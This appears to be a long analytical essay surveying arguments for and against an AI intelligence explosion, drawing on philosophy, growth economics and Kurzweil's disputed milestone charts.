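Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He relies on a 2022 study by Neil Thompson, Shuning Ge and Gabriel Manso, who looked at chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In every field, the computing power used grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly.

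He supports this by arguing that the opposite view has an absurd consequence. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence grew in proportion to transistor count, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. He writes that anyone who believes this has to explain what "intelligence" means here and why such an increase should bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design AI.

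This evidence is inconclusive because a gain can be linear on one scale and exponential on another. Walsh, though a sceptic himself, points out that exponential growth becomes linear when measured in logarithms. Chess and Go ratings, for example, use the Elo system, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score ten times as much. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating grows linearly. But the ratio of its expected score to that of its original version grows exponentially, from 10 to 1 after one decade to 100 to 1 after two and 1,000 to 1 after three.

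Thorstad invites defenders of the singularity to suggest a better measure that does rise exponentially. The growth models use the amount of research AI systems can do. Twice as much hardware can run twice as many copies of a system, even if it would make each copy only slightly more capable. The commenter on Thorstad's paper similarly argues that a huge supply of AI labour would matter a great deal in practice, whether or not any single machine was orders of magnitude smarter than a person.

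This reply supports only part of the original claim, because it argues for what Ord calls a labour explosion but not for Good's prediction of far more intelligent machines.

### The objections to Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers, one of the two philosophers who have defended the hypothesis at greatest length, supported his proportionality thesis with the gap between Turing and an average person. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the early days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it is weak evidence of what would happen after many rounds of self-improvement. He also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but didn't design a computer, and Turing's achievements may show only that the gap in design ability was large.

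These objections succeed against the example. Yudkowsky offers other evidence in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in response to a sceptical essay. Human ancestors evolved larger brains over several million years. Because large brains have biological drawbacks, he infers that each addition to their size was bringing increasing returns. This evidence spans a much wider range of intelligence than the difference between two people, but it still stops at the human level, and evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not skill at designing minds.

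Bostrom's argument uses a simple equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. If smarter systems supply more effort and recalcitrance stays low, the growth of intelligence accelerates.

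Thorstad finds Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance weak. Some describe plausible improvements, such as making a simulated brain more efficient, training AI on a whole library or buying faster computers, but nothing suggests that these gains would continue long enough to produce superintelligence. Others, such as the possibility that one clever piece of software might be enough, only restate the hope that recalcitrance will be low. Bostrom also suggests that recalcitrance might fall as intelligence rises, because computing capacity has doubled every eighteen months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that research on chips rose eighteenfold, and concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

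The first half of that reply is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow for hardware. Bostrom defines recalcitrance as effort per unit of improvement, while the eighteenfold rise is in effort per doubling, and each doubling adds twice as many transistors as the one before. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors added per year rose about three millionfold, so the effort per added transistor fell by a factor of about 165,000. If intelligence is measured in transistors, Bostrom's equation still gives explosive growth. But if intelligence rises only with the logarithm of the transistor count, recalcitrance rose eighteenfold over the same period. Thorstad's objection therefore depends on his claim that intelligence lags behind hardware.

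*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) shows that the growth predicted by Bostrom's equation depends heavily on how recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, changes. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and growth becomes linear in the long run. Benthall doesn't claim to know which case is correct, but sees plausible reasons for recalcitrance to rise, including the need to search for ever more obscure discoveries.

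### The complexity brake

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves argued that scientists need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories as they go deeper into a natural system. They called this the "complexity brake" and thought it would fundamentally slow progress in understanding the mind.

Paul Allen and Mark Greaves directed the argument at Kurzweil's predicted dates. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they saw three ways to get the software for human-level AI: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating it, or creating an equivalent from scratch. They thought a detailed understanding was unlikely by 2045 because science would have to accelerate massively.

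A week later, in *Kurzweil responds* (Kurzweil, 2011), Kurzweil complained that Allen seemed not to have read *The Singularity Is Near*, and that the article cited only Kurzweil's 2001 essay and ignored the book's arguments. One of these, which Kurzweil had also used against Kevin Kelly in 2006, was based on the small size of the genome. By his figures, a brain has about 100 trillion connections, at least a million for every byte of its design, so the genome can't specify them one by one.

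That is a good reason to think the brain's design is simpler than its wiring looks, but a weaker reason to think people will soon understand it, since a short recipe can be very hard to work out from the finished product. AI developers took the third route and trained neural networks without first explaining the brain. The complexity brake may well have slowed neuroscience, but AI research largely avoided it. It could still apply to AI research if each improvement needs more specialised knowledge than the last, although the ability to hold large amounts of knowledge is one of a machine's clearest advantages.

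### Doing a task and improving at it

Walsh expected superhuman AI within thirty or forty years of 2016, so his doubts are only about what happens after that. He thinks Chalmers and others confuse the ability to do a task with the ability to get better at it. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, had greatly improved speech and image recognition by 2016. But a network that recognised speech better was no better at improving deep learning, and people still had to design each advance. People also find it much easier to learn a new skill than to get better at learning, and average intelligence has risen only slowly over the past century.

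Yampolskiy replies, much as Good argued, that a superintelligent system would be better than people at AI research, and so would improve intelligence further if that is possible. But he admits that the possibility is speculative, and considers this objection probably the strongest of Walsh's six.

The objection is strongest against the systems Walsh had in mind, such as those that recognise speech, a skill that contributes nothing to AI research. Writing code is a large part of that research, so a system that gets better at programming also gets better at some of the work of improving itself. Walsh's distinction still applies to the rest of that work, such as deciding which ideas are worth trying.

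Walsh also gives a version of the stalled sequence that Chalmers described, in which each generation gains half as much as the one before and the system never reaches more than double its original intelligence. Yampolskiy answers that shrinking gains can also add up to infinity, as in the harmonic series:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + …

This is correct, but the series grows extremely slowly. If a machine starts with an intelligence of 1 and gains 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4, and so on, it needs more than 12,000 generations to become ten times as intelligent. At one generation a day, that takes 34 years. Becoming a hundred times as intelligent would take about 10^43 generations. Shrinking gains like these could produce an explosion only if the generations also became very short, as in Ord's example. Yampolskiy's other reply, that a system that improves may also make better discoveries, is more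 promising because the gains then need not shrink.

Walsh gives two further arguments, both weaker. He takes Vinge's example of a fast-thinking dog and doubts that it would ever play chess. Yampolskiy suspects that it might learn with thousands of years of training, though nobody can test this. Walsh also points out that some mathematical problems are impossible for any computer, and others grow harder so quickly that even exponential improvement can't keep up. Yampolskiy reasonably answers that a machine doesn't have to solve these to be superintelligent, since people can't solve them either.

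### Intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, creator of the AI programming library Keras, doubts that anyone can raise intelligence just by improving a brain. In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, he argued that intelligence is always part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. Children who grow up without human contact never learn to speak. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have had few chances to use their gifts, and today's most intelligent people don't take over the world. Chollet concluded that civilisation as a whole designs AI, and that no single machine will be able to design a better one, any more than a single person can.

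He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. On this view, there is no general intelligence, only skill at particular problems.

Yudkowsky's reply to the theorem is convincing. Most of the problems it covers have no pattern at all, and the real world is full of patterns. Suppose you predict the tosses of a coin that may be biased. A simple rule, due to Laplace, estimates the chance of heads after M heads and N tails as

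(M + 1)/(M + N + 2)

After four heads and no tails, the rule gives a probability of 5/6 that the next flip is heads. It adjusts to any bias, so it is more general than a rule that always predicts heads with a probability of 73 percent. A person is more general still, and will notice if heads and tails alternate. Both the rule and the person have an advantage only because the world has patterns.

Yudkowsky also thinks MIRI's reply answers the argument from culture with the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go. People had built up their knowledge of the game over many generations, and even a very talented person couldn't rediscover it alone. AlphaGo Zero surpassed that knowledge in three days by playing against itself. On the limits of human genius, he observes that the most intelligent chimpanzees can't build rockets either, and that we couldn't have inferred from this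 what people could do.

Go is an unusually favourable case, however, because the rules are known exactly and the program can generate as many games as it needs. Benthall explains why other subjects are harder. A system can make better predictions by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting with better assumptions or using better data. Accuracy can't get better than perfect, speed depends on the hardware, and a system needs evidence to know which starting assumptions are better. So the gains eventually have to come from new hardware and new data, which the system can't get by thinking alone. Yudkowsky accepts that some experience is always necessary, but asks why a machine should need enough of it to be slowed down much.

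Chollet's last argument was that science already improves itself, because discoveries lead to better tools, yet it advances at a steady pace. He thought physics made about as much progress between 1900 and 1950 as between 1950 and 2000. Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent history but blames human institutions, an explanation that is hard to test. He also points to the world economy, which grows exponentially despite its many bottlenecks.

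Chollet later argued less from impossibility and more from bottlenecks. In AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, he calls recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing" and accepts that any kind of problem-solving can be accelerated. But he says that "no system exists in isolation", so when one part of a system improves, another part starts to hold the system back.

### The shortage of computing power for experiments

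Thorstad makes the same argument with some arithmetic that he takes from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. Suppose a job takes ten hours, and one of those hours goes on work that nobody can speed up. Even if the other nine hours shrink to nothing, the job still takes an hour, so it gets at most ten times faster. More generally, if a share f of the work stays at its old speed and the rest goes s times as fast, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

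1/(f + (1 − f)/s)

If a tenth of a job stays at its original speed, speeding up the rest tenfold makes the whole job 5.3 times as fast. Speeding up the rest a hundredfold makes the whole job 9.2 times as fast, and a thousandfold increase makes it 9.9 times as fast.

Experiments are likely to be the slow part of AI research. A researcher with an idea for a better training method has to train a model to find out whether it works, which can occupy many chips for days or weeks. If a company replaced its researchers with a thousand times as many AI systems, it would have far more ideas but no more chips to test them on, and the AI systems would need some of those chips to run.

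In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky guessed that researchers who thought a thousand times faster might make progress 50 times faster, because they would choose smaller experiments that needed less computing power. He thought that computers a thousand times faster would speed up progress by at most a factor of 5. If the real gain from faster computers is anywhere near that, the formula above is too rigid. Under the formula, faster researchers can make progress 50 times faster only if about 2 percent of the work consists of waiting for computers, and faster computers could then save only that 2 percent. Both guesses can be right only if thinking and computing can partly replace each other.

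Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), which shows how easily one input can take the place of another. A common formula for the output Y from computing power K and research labour L, with equal weights, is

Y = (½·K^ρ + ½·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

For σ = 1, the formula becomes Y = √(K·L). The table shows how much research speeds up when labour increases and computing power stays the same.

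| Increase in labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 times | 1.998 | 32 | 266 |

When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and extra labour soon adds almost nothing. In the first column, extra labour can at most double the speed, the same limit that would apply if half of the work could not be sped up. When σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling, but ideas may still become harder to find so quickly that no explosion occurs.

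Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data from 2014 to 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Computing power and labour came out as substitutes in the simpler of their two models, but as complements in the one that takes into account the size of the leading AI models.

The two results differ because they are based on different ways of counting experiments. If a company has ten times as many chips as before, it can run ten times as many experiments of a fixed size. But if its best model also takes ten times as much computing power to train, it can run no more full-scale experiments than before. The second count is right if researchers can learn what they need only from near-full-scale tests. If small tests reliably predict what will work in large models, the first is closer to the truth,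 and AI researchers could do much more with a fixed stock of chips. Data from four companies over a decade can't show which count is right, particularly since none of the companies had nearly as much AI labour as an intelligence explosion would involve.

Better judgement about which experiments to run would also save computing power. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, uses a simulation to examine how much this could help. An agent looks for useful ideas by testing them one at a time. With probability b it picks the best idea available, and otherwise it picks at random from a pool in which a share q of the ideas are useful. Its chance of success on each test is therefore

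b + (1 − b)·q

If one idea in ten is useful, an agent with b = 0.9 succeeds 91 percent of the time and one with b = 0.1 succeeds 19 percent, so the better agent makes discoveries 4.8 times as fast. This advantage grows as useful ideas become rarer, but it can't exceed 9, the ratio of the two values of b. In Luuk's simulations it ranged from 1.8 to 8.9. Test speed mattered even more. An agent that always chose the best idea finished in 9.4 units of time when tests were quick, but needed 902 when each test took a hundred times as long.

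The ceiling in this model comes partly from its assumptions. An agent can do no better than always picking the best idea on the list, so the model excludes agents that think of ideas nobody else would have listed. It also excludes agents that invent quicker tests, which Yudkowsky expected fast researchers to do. Luuk accepts that the bottleneck is weaker in purely digital work. AI research is digital, but training a large model can still take months, so how much AI can speed up the research depends largely on how much researchers can learn from smaller, cheaper experiments.

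## The case that people and institutions set the pace

Some writers expect AI to keep improving quickly but doubt that this will cause a sudden break in history. People still have to turn AI into products, reorganise their work around it and change their laws, and much of the economy is physical work. If these writers are right, machines could surpass people at most intellectual work while daily life took decades to change.

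### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor named this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to oppose the idea of AI as something like a separate species, autonomous and potentially superintelligent. They don't mean that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal. They describe today's AI as normal technology, predict that it will remain so for the foreseeable future, and advise treating it that way.

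The prediction depends on distinguishing methods, applications and adoption. Researchers invent methods, such as large language models. Companies use them to build applications, such as a code editor with built-in AI. People and organisations then adopt the applications. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, splits adoption into two stages. Individuals first use AI to create simple apps. Later, people adapt what they do to the technology, which might lead to extreme personalisation.

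Narayanan and Kapoor expect the use of AI in fields where mistakes are dangerous to lag decades behind what the methods can do, because organisations and regulators limit how fast it spreads. They also think exam results and benchmarks are poor guides to economic effects. Passing a law exam is evidence that a model's methods have improved, but a law firm needs a reliable product and a way to fit it into its work.

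The history of electricity shows why adaptation can take so long. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. Productivity rose substantially only after they redesigned whole factories around electric power, some forty years after the first power stations opened.

### The 2026 revision

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) announced a research organisation called STABL. They call advanced AI a transformative technology, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they still hold that the speed of human and organisational change will limit the transformation of society more than progress in capabilities will.

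They criticise two opposite mistakes. Many heads of AI companies expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, and some of the industry's strongest critics agree, so they concentrate on slowing AI down. Other people treat today's professions and rules as fixed and want technology to fit them.

Clinical trials take years, which some people cite against predictions that superintelligence will rapidly cure nearly all diseases. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are slow, but they call this only a starting point for asking whether researchers could test more drugs in computer simulations and whether regulators could work differently. Their forecast of slow change is therefore less firm than it looks, because successful reforms would remove some of the obstacles it depends on.

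They concede less about recursive self-improvement. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended tasks. Most tests of progress towards self-improvement use tasks of the first kind. In their first trials of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. They plan to repeat the trials with newer models to get early warning if this changes.

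The revision mostly changes the emphasis. Electricity was transformative too, so the authors concede little by calling AI transformative. But they presented the 2025 essay as an alternative to the vision of AI as a potential superintelligence, and they now put measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement first on their research agenda.

### Weak links

Economists reach a similar conclusion by calculating how much an economy gains when only some of its tasks improve. They call a task a "weak link" if it holds back output however well the other tasks are done. Similarly, the failure of a rubber seal, called an O-ring, destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, regardless of how well its other parts worked.

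Charles Jones observes that a desk computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet its user is not 100 million times more productive (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026). One reason, Jones writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), is that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

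Suppose an insurer settles claims by means of two tasks. Computers process documents, and people inspect damaged buildings. Let M be the amount of document work and H the amount of inspection. If the tasks have equal weight and an elasticity of substitution σ of 0.5, so that neither can easily replace the other, output is

Y = 2/(1/M + 1/H)

The table assumes that document work doubles every two years while inspection improves by 1 percent a year.

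| Year | Document work | Inspection | Output | Yearly growth of output over the past decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| 10 | 32 | 1.10 | 2.14 | 7.9% |
| 20 | 1,024 | 1.22 | 2.44 | 1.3% |
| 30 | 32,768 | 1.35 | 2.70 | 1.0% |

Output can never exceed twice the amount of inspection. After thirty years, the company grows only as fast as its inspectors improve, and even infinitely fast computers would add almost nothing.

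A real insurer would try to automate the inspections too. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) find that most past growth came from moving tasks from people to machines. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, at least 87 percent of their productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened.

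Jones and Tonetti also ask what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share s of GDP, total output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2 percent of American GDP, and they assume that thinking work AI could do accounts for half of all pay, or a third of GDP. Their preferred value of σ is 0.3.

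| Share automated | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third (thinking work) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

With σ = 0.3, unlimited thinking work at no cost would make the economy only about 19 percent larger. The calculation leaves out the displaced workers, who could take up the remaining tasks and raise output further. The gain also depends heavily on σ and becomes infinite when σ reaches 1.

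Jones and Tonetti then simulate an economy in which automation speeds up research and research speeds up automation. If machines keep improving at their historical rate, annual growth rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and in 2060 people are 13 percent richer than they would be without the acceleration. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, annual growth reaches 6.1 percent in 2030 and 9.6 percent in 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

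The historical estimates are less certain than these figures suggest. The economists used ChatGPT's research tool to estimate how many tasks businesses had automated. If the true rate of automation was half the tool's estimate, the minimum advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The simulations also show that growth figures are a poor guide to what comes later. In the slower scenario, an economy that eventually automates everything and one that never automates the last 3 percent of tasks look the same for 75 years.

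Forecasts for the near future vary widely. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes three paths to 2030. On the most modest path, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. On the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, the economy grows by 15 percent a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Anthropic's institute published the study. Jones became an employee of the company in June 2026, as disclosed in *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), 冷眸's Chinese translation of his essay.

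In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) say they think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening. But they call economic growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable guess, which they say would still be massive.

### Nordhaus's tests

In some growth models, economic output reaches a singularity, becoming infinite in a finite time. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, cites William Nordhaus for an economist's overview of the idea. In 2015 Nordhaus proposed ways to check whether a singularity was approaching. In his model, this depends mainly on whether information can easily replace other goods and inputs.

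If it can, several trends should already be visible:

- Consumers should spend a growing share of their money on information goods as these get cheaper.
- Productivity and wages should grow faster and faster.
- Capital, such as machines and software, should earn a growing share of income, with less going to workers.
- Computers and software should make up a growing share of all capital.
- The price of capital goods should fall ever faster, and the amount of capital should grow ever faster relative to output.

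Most of the tests came out negative, and productivity growth in particular was not speeding up. Capital's share of income and the share of computers and software in capital had both risen, but so slowly that a singularity would still be many decades away. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, and he repeated that conclusion in a revised version of the paper in 2021.

Newer figures are relevant to two of the tests. In the data that Jones and Tonetti use, capital's share of income in American business rose from 33 percent in 2000 to 42 percent in 2023, the direction Nordhaus's model requires. There is still little sign of an explosion in productivity. *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (Frey, 2026) reports that American output per hour grew at an annual rate of 1.8 percent at the end of 2025. A measure that removes the effect of working people and machines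 harder rose only 0.2 percent over the year. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), whose analysis dates mostly from June, attributes the recent pickup in productivity to causes that predate generative AI. It finds that adoption is growing fast, but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

These tests would give a late warning, however, because an AI system improving itself rapidly inside a laboratory would barely affect national statistics until people outside the laboratory started to use it.

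### Quiggin's argument about demand

The Australian economist John Quiggin looks at what people do with cheaper computing. In *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), he reposted his review of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, which he wrote when the book came out, because he thought it already contained the analysis the current debate needs. The original, *Singularity draft review* (John Q, 2005), accepts for the sake of argument that computing keeps getting a thousand times cheaper every twenty years.

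Quiggin thought this could have two different results. If computers went on doing mostly the same things at almost no cost, their contribution to growth would fade to nothing, and the rest of the economy would carry on as before. But if digital methods took over one activity after another, each would start to improve at the pace of computing. This had happened in communications, where technical progress jumped from 4 or 5 percent a year to 70 percent around 1990. A few years of such growth across the economy would upset most economic forecasts, even if it fell short of Kurzweil's Singularity.

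The outcome depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. If the price halves ten times, it falls to about a thousandth of its original level. With an elasticity of 1, people then buy about a thousand times as much and spend the same amount. With an elasticity of 0.5, they buy only 32 times as much, and their spending falls to 1/32 of its original level. With an elasticity of 1.5, their spending rises 32-fold. Steady growth therefore needs an elasticity very close to 1, a balance economists call a knife-edge.

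Quiggin suggested that the balance might hold if most problems eventually become like weather forecasting, one of Thorstad's examples of exponential growth in computing power producing linear gains.

His argument is closely related to the weak-link model, in which a task that gets cheaper takes a smaller share of spending when σ is below 1. With σ at 0.3, computing should have shrunk to a tiny part of the economy long ago, but Quiggin says its share has stayed roughly constant for decades. Jones and Tonetti's account of automation can explain this. Cheaper machines lower the share, but businesses keep giving computers new tasks, which raises it. The answer to Quiggin's question about AI therefore depends largely on how many new tasks people find for it.

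Quiggin (2026), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, grants that AI would take over the economy if superintelligent agents existed. He finds it "a bit more plausible" that AI will transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unaffected, in which case most of the money invested in giant data centres would be lost. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026), the economist Diane Coyle makes the related complaint that almost all economic studies of AI focus on how much more people could produce, and few address what they would want the extra output for.

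### Could AI remove the slow steps?

Critics reply that AI will take over the slow tasks too. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts that the economy will be growing by at least 30 percent a year by 2040, because robots will replace people in the tasks that now limit growth, and will do so sooner than Jones allows. New companies run mostly by AI could also skip the slow work of reorganising old ones, just as a new factory could be designed for electric motors from the start.

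Jones and Tonetti accept the main point. In their model, growth explodes if machines eventually become cheaper than people at every task, so they disagree with these critics mostly about dates and the last few tasks. They doubt that machines will soon rewire renovated buildings, run kindergarten classes or care for a confused dementia patient overnight. Moll and Imas likewise limit their claim to the next 10 to 15 years and make no claim about 2080 or 2100. Kapoor and colleagues agree that people can remove many bottlenecks, but expect this to require institutional reform as well as better AI.

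Another reply is that competition makes delay risky. A company that waits ten years to adopt AI may lose its customers to one that doesn't, and governments fear falling behind their rivals. The LessWrong essay *AI is not normal technology* argues that the West can't risk slowing its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks. It also objects that a gradual start doesn't show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, on Substack, oliviahelens nevertheless thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035.

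The argument that competition will speed up adoption works better against Narayanan and Kapoor than against the economists. In Jones and Tonetti's model, businesses automate a task as soon as a machine can do it more cheaply, with no delay from habit or caution, and growth still accelerates slowly. Competition also does little to shorten delays that the law imposes on every company equally, such as clinical trials, unless countries start to compete by relaxing their rules.

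The most important reply is that an intelligence explosion would not need wide adoption. An AI company could use its own systems to build better ones while hospitals, courts and most businesses carried on as before. The weak-link model of the economy does not rule this out, though AI research has its own bottlenecks. Moll and Imas already combine an explosion in capabilities with moderate economic growth, and Kapoor and colleagues treat self-improvement as an open question that needs testing.

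Slow adoption would not necessarily delay the dangers. Jones points out that weak links may even bring them forward, because someone who breaks a single link can do great damage. A criminal with an AI system that is superhuman at programming could attack the financial system long before most businesses had learned to use one well.

However, the laboratories depend on the rest of the economy for money. Quiggin expects data-centre construction to come to a "shuddering halt" if customers buy too little AI to pay for it. Any intelligence explosion would then have to come from better software running on the chips the companies already had.

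## Does the history of technology show the acceleration Kurzweil describes?

Quiggin and the economists accept that computing keeps getting cheaper and ask what people will do with it. Kurzweil goes much further with his law of accelerating returns, claiming that the pace of change has been rising since life began and that the growth of computing power per dollar is itself speeding up. He supports the first claim with a chart of milestones and the second with the prices of real machines.

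### The milestone chart

In the first chapter of his 2005 book, Kurzweil plots major events from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the years by ten. The gap between events shrinks from two billion years, between the origin of life and the first complex cells, to fourteen years, between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. The points in between lie close to a straight line, which Kurzweil takes as a sign of continual acceleration.

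The dates have good support. *Countdown to Singularity*, Kurzweil's list of sources for the chart, cites specialist papers on fossils, early humans and the origins of farming. The choice of events is more doubtful, so he adds a second chart that combines fifteen lists of key events, from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan. These lists show the same trend, and he concludes that the trend does not depend on his choice of events.

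Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, had collected these lists for two articles of his own. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), a hostile review of Kurzweil's book, he describes their weaknesses. One list came without dates, so he added them himself. Another consisted of his own guesses, and the remaining lists heavily influenced both. One source was a biology professor's class assignment on the internet. Only Sagan's list came with dates and covered the whole period. The fifteenth, which Kurzweil counted as a separate list, was an average that Modis had calculated from thirteen of the others.

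In a later chapter, *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) explains how he reduced the lists to 28 "canonical milestones", which Kurzweil also plots. He pooled 302 events and counted how many fell into each of a series of periods, with longer periods for the more distant past. He then merged each cluster of events into one milestone. For example, the structure of DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy became a single milestone fifty years before 2000. Kurzweil says this removes noise from the data, but it tends to produce milestones that crowd toward the present, because a recent cluster covers a few decades while one in the distant past can cover many millions of years.

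### Why recent events crowd together

People also know much more about the recent past. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, the science writer Adam Becker illustrates this with a game from the critic Chuck Klosterman, in which players work backwards, naming a real person from each century. The twentieth century is easy, but few players get much further back than the fifteenth. Becker points out that Kurzweil's list omits gunpowder, Newton's physics, the germ theory of disease, the railway and the telegraph. For earlier periods, the list mostly follows the branch of evolution that led to humans.

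The blog post *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006) shows that this habit is enough to produce Kurzweil's straight line. Someone who wants a list to cover all of history and still include recent events can conveniently choose events evenly spaced on a logarithmic timeline, such as 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. The gaps between them are 9,000, 900 and 90 years. Each gap is nine-tenths of the time since the earlier event, so the points form a straight line on Kurzweil's chart, even if important events happened at a constant rate.

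Modis's milestones follow this pattern closely. From the invention of writing to the discovery of DNA's structure, they lie 4,907, 2,437, 1,440, 539, 223, 100 and 50 years before 2000. Over the whole series, from the Big Bang to 1950, each milestone is on average 47 percent as far back as the one before, and every step is between 25 and 65 percent.

Some researchers see a law of history in this regularity. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* finds that the milestones follow a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date, and that a separate series by the historian Alexander Panov does too. But events spaced evenly on a logarithmic timeline always produce a hyperbola that reaches infinity at whatever date the list maker chose as the present. A good fit could therefore come from real acceleration or from a bias in choosing events. Adding more lists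 doesn't help, because everyone who compiled them was looking back from about the same time.

Modis took this possibility seriously in an afterthought to the 2012 chapter, asking whether the crowding was "simply a matter of perception". Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the internet, and he wondered whether anyone would know what Facebook was in a thousand years. He wrote that people's fading memory of older events would be enough to explain the pattern.

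The acceleration may still be real. People who used stone tools might see no change in a thousand years, whereas technology has changed noticeably in the past century. But the acceleration could have a simpler cause than technology speeding up its own development. The blogger who wrote the 2006 post had earlier argued that population growth could explain the faster pace of the last two thousand years, since more people make more discoveries. We can't tell from the chart which explanation is right.

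### A Singularity that is always near

Kevin Drum (2005), a blogger for the *Washington Monthly*, agreed with Kurzweil about the future of AI but noticed that the milestone chart stopped about thirty years before the book came out. He extended the line to the previous month, found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart, and joked that the Singularity should be imminent.

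Kevin Kelly took this further in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on his website, The Technium. He wrote that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, it would have suggested that the Singularity was happening then.

Modis's milestones support Kelly. Counting back from 1800 hardly changes the position of events thousands or millions of years old. Among the more recent milestones, writing came about 4,700 years before 1800 and 2,470 years before the next milestone, while the printing press came 339 years before 1800 and 316 years before the next. The line becomes less regular at the end, but it would still look fairly straight on a scale of billions of years, so Franklin would have seen events speeding up toward 1800.

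Kurzweil answered Drum by email, and in his 2006 response to Kelly he called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". A logarithmic axis that counts years before the present can't continue into the future. He said a trend can be extended only on a linear time axis, and only after checking that nothing will stop the growth. The milestone charts were meant only to show that change had accelerated in the past. As an example of a trend that might be extended, he pointed to another chart in the book, on how quickly new communication technologies came into mass use.

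This is a good answer to Drum. But if the chart is meant only to show past acceleration, the bias in choosing events becomes a more serious problem, because it casts doubt on whether that acceleration happened.

Kelly also argued that an exponential curve has the same shape everywhere, so its steep part always seems to be just ahead. Kurzweil agreed about the shape but replied that the consequences depend on the level. When the early internet grew from 10,000 to 20,000 computers in a year, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, the same rate of growth took it from 10 million to 20 million, which affected far more people. Kurzweil is right, but this means that a date for the Singularity has to come from a threshold, such as the computing power of a human brain, and not from the shape of the curve.

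### Will the pace of change slow down?

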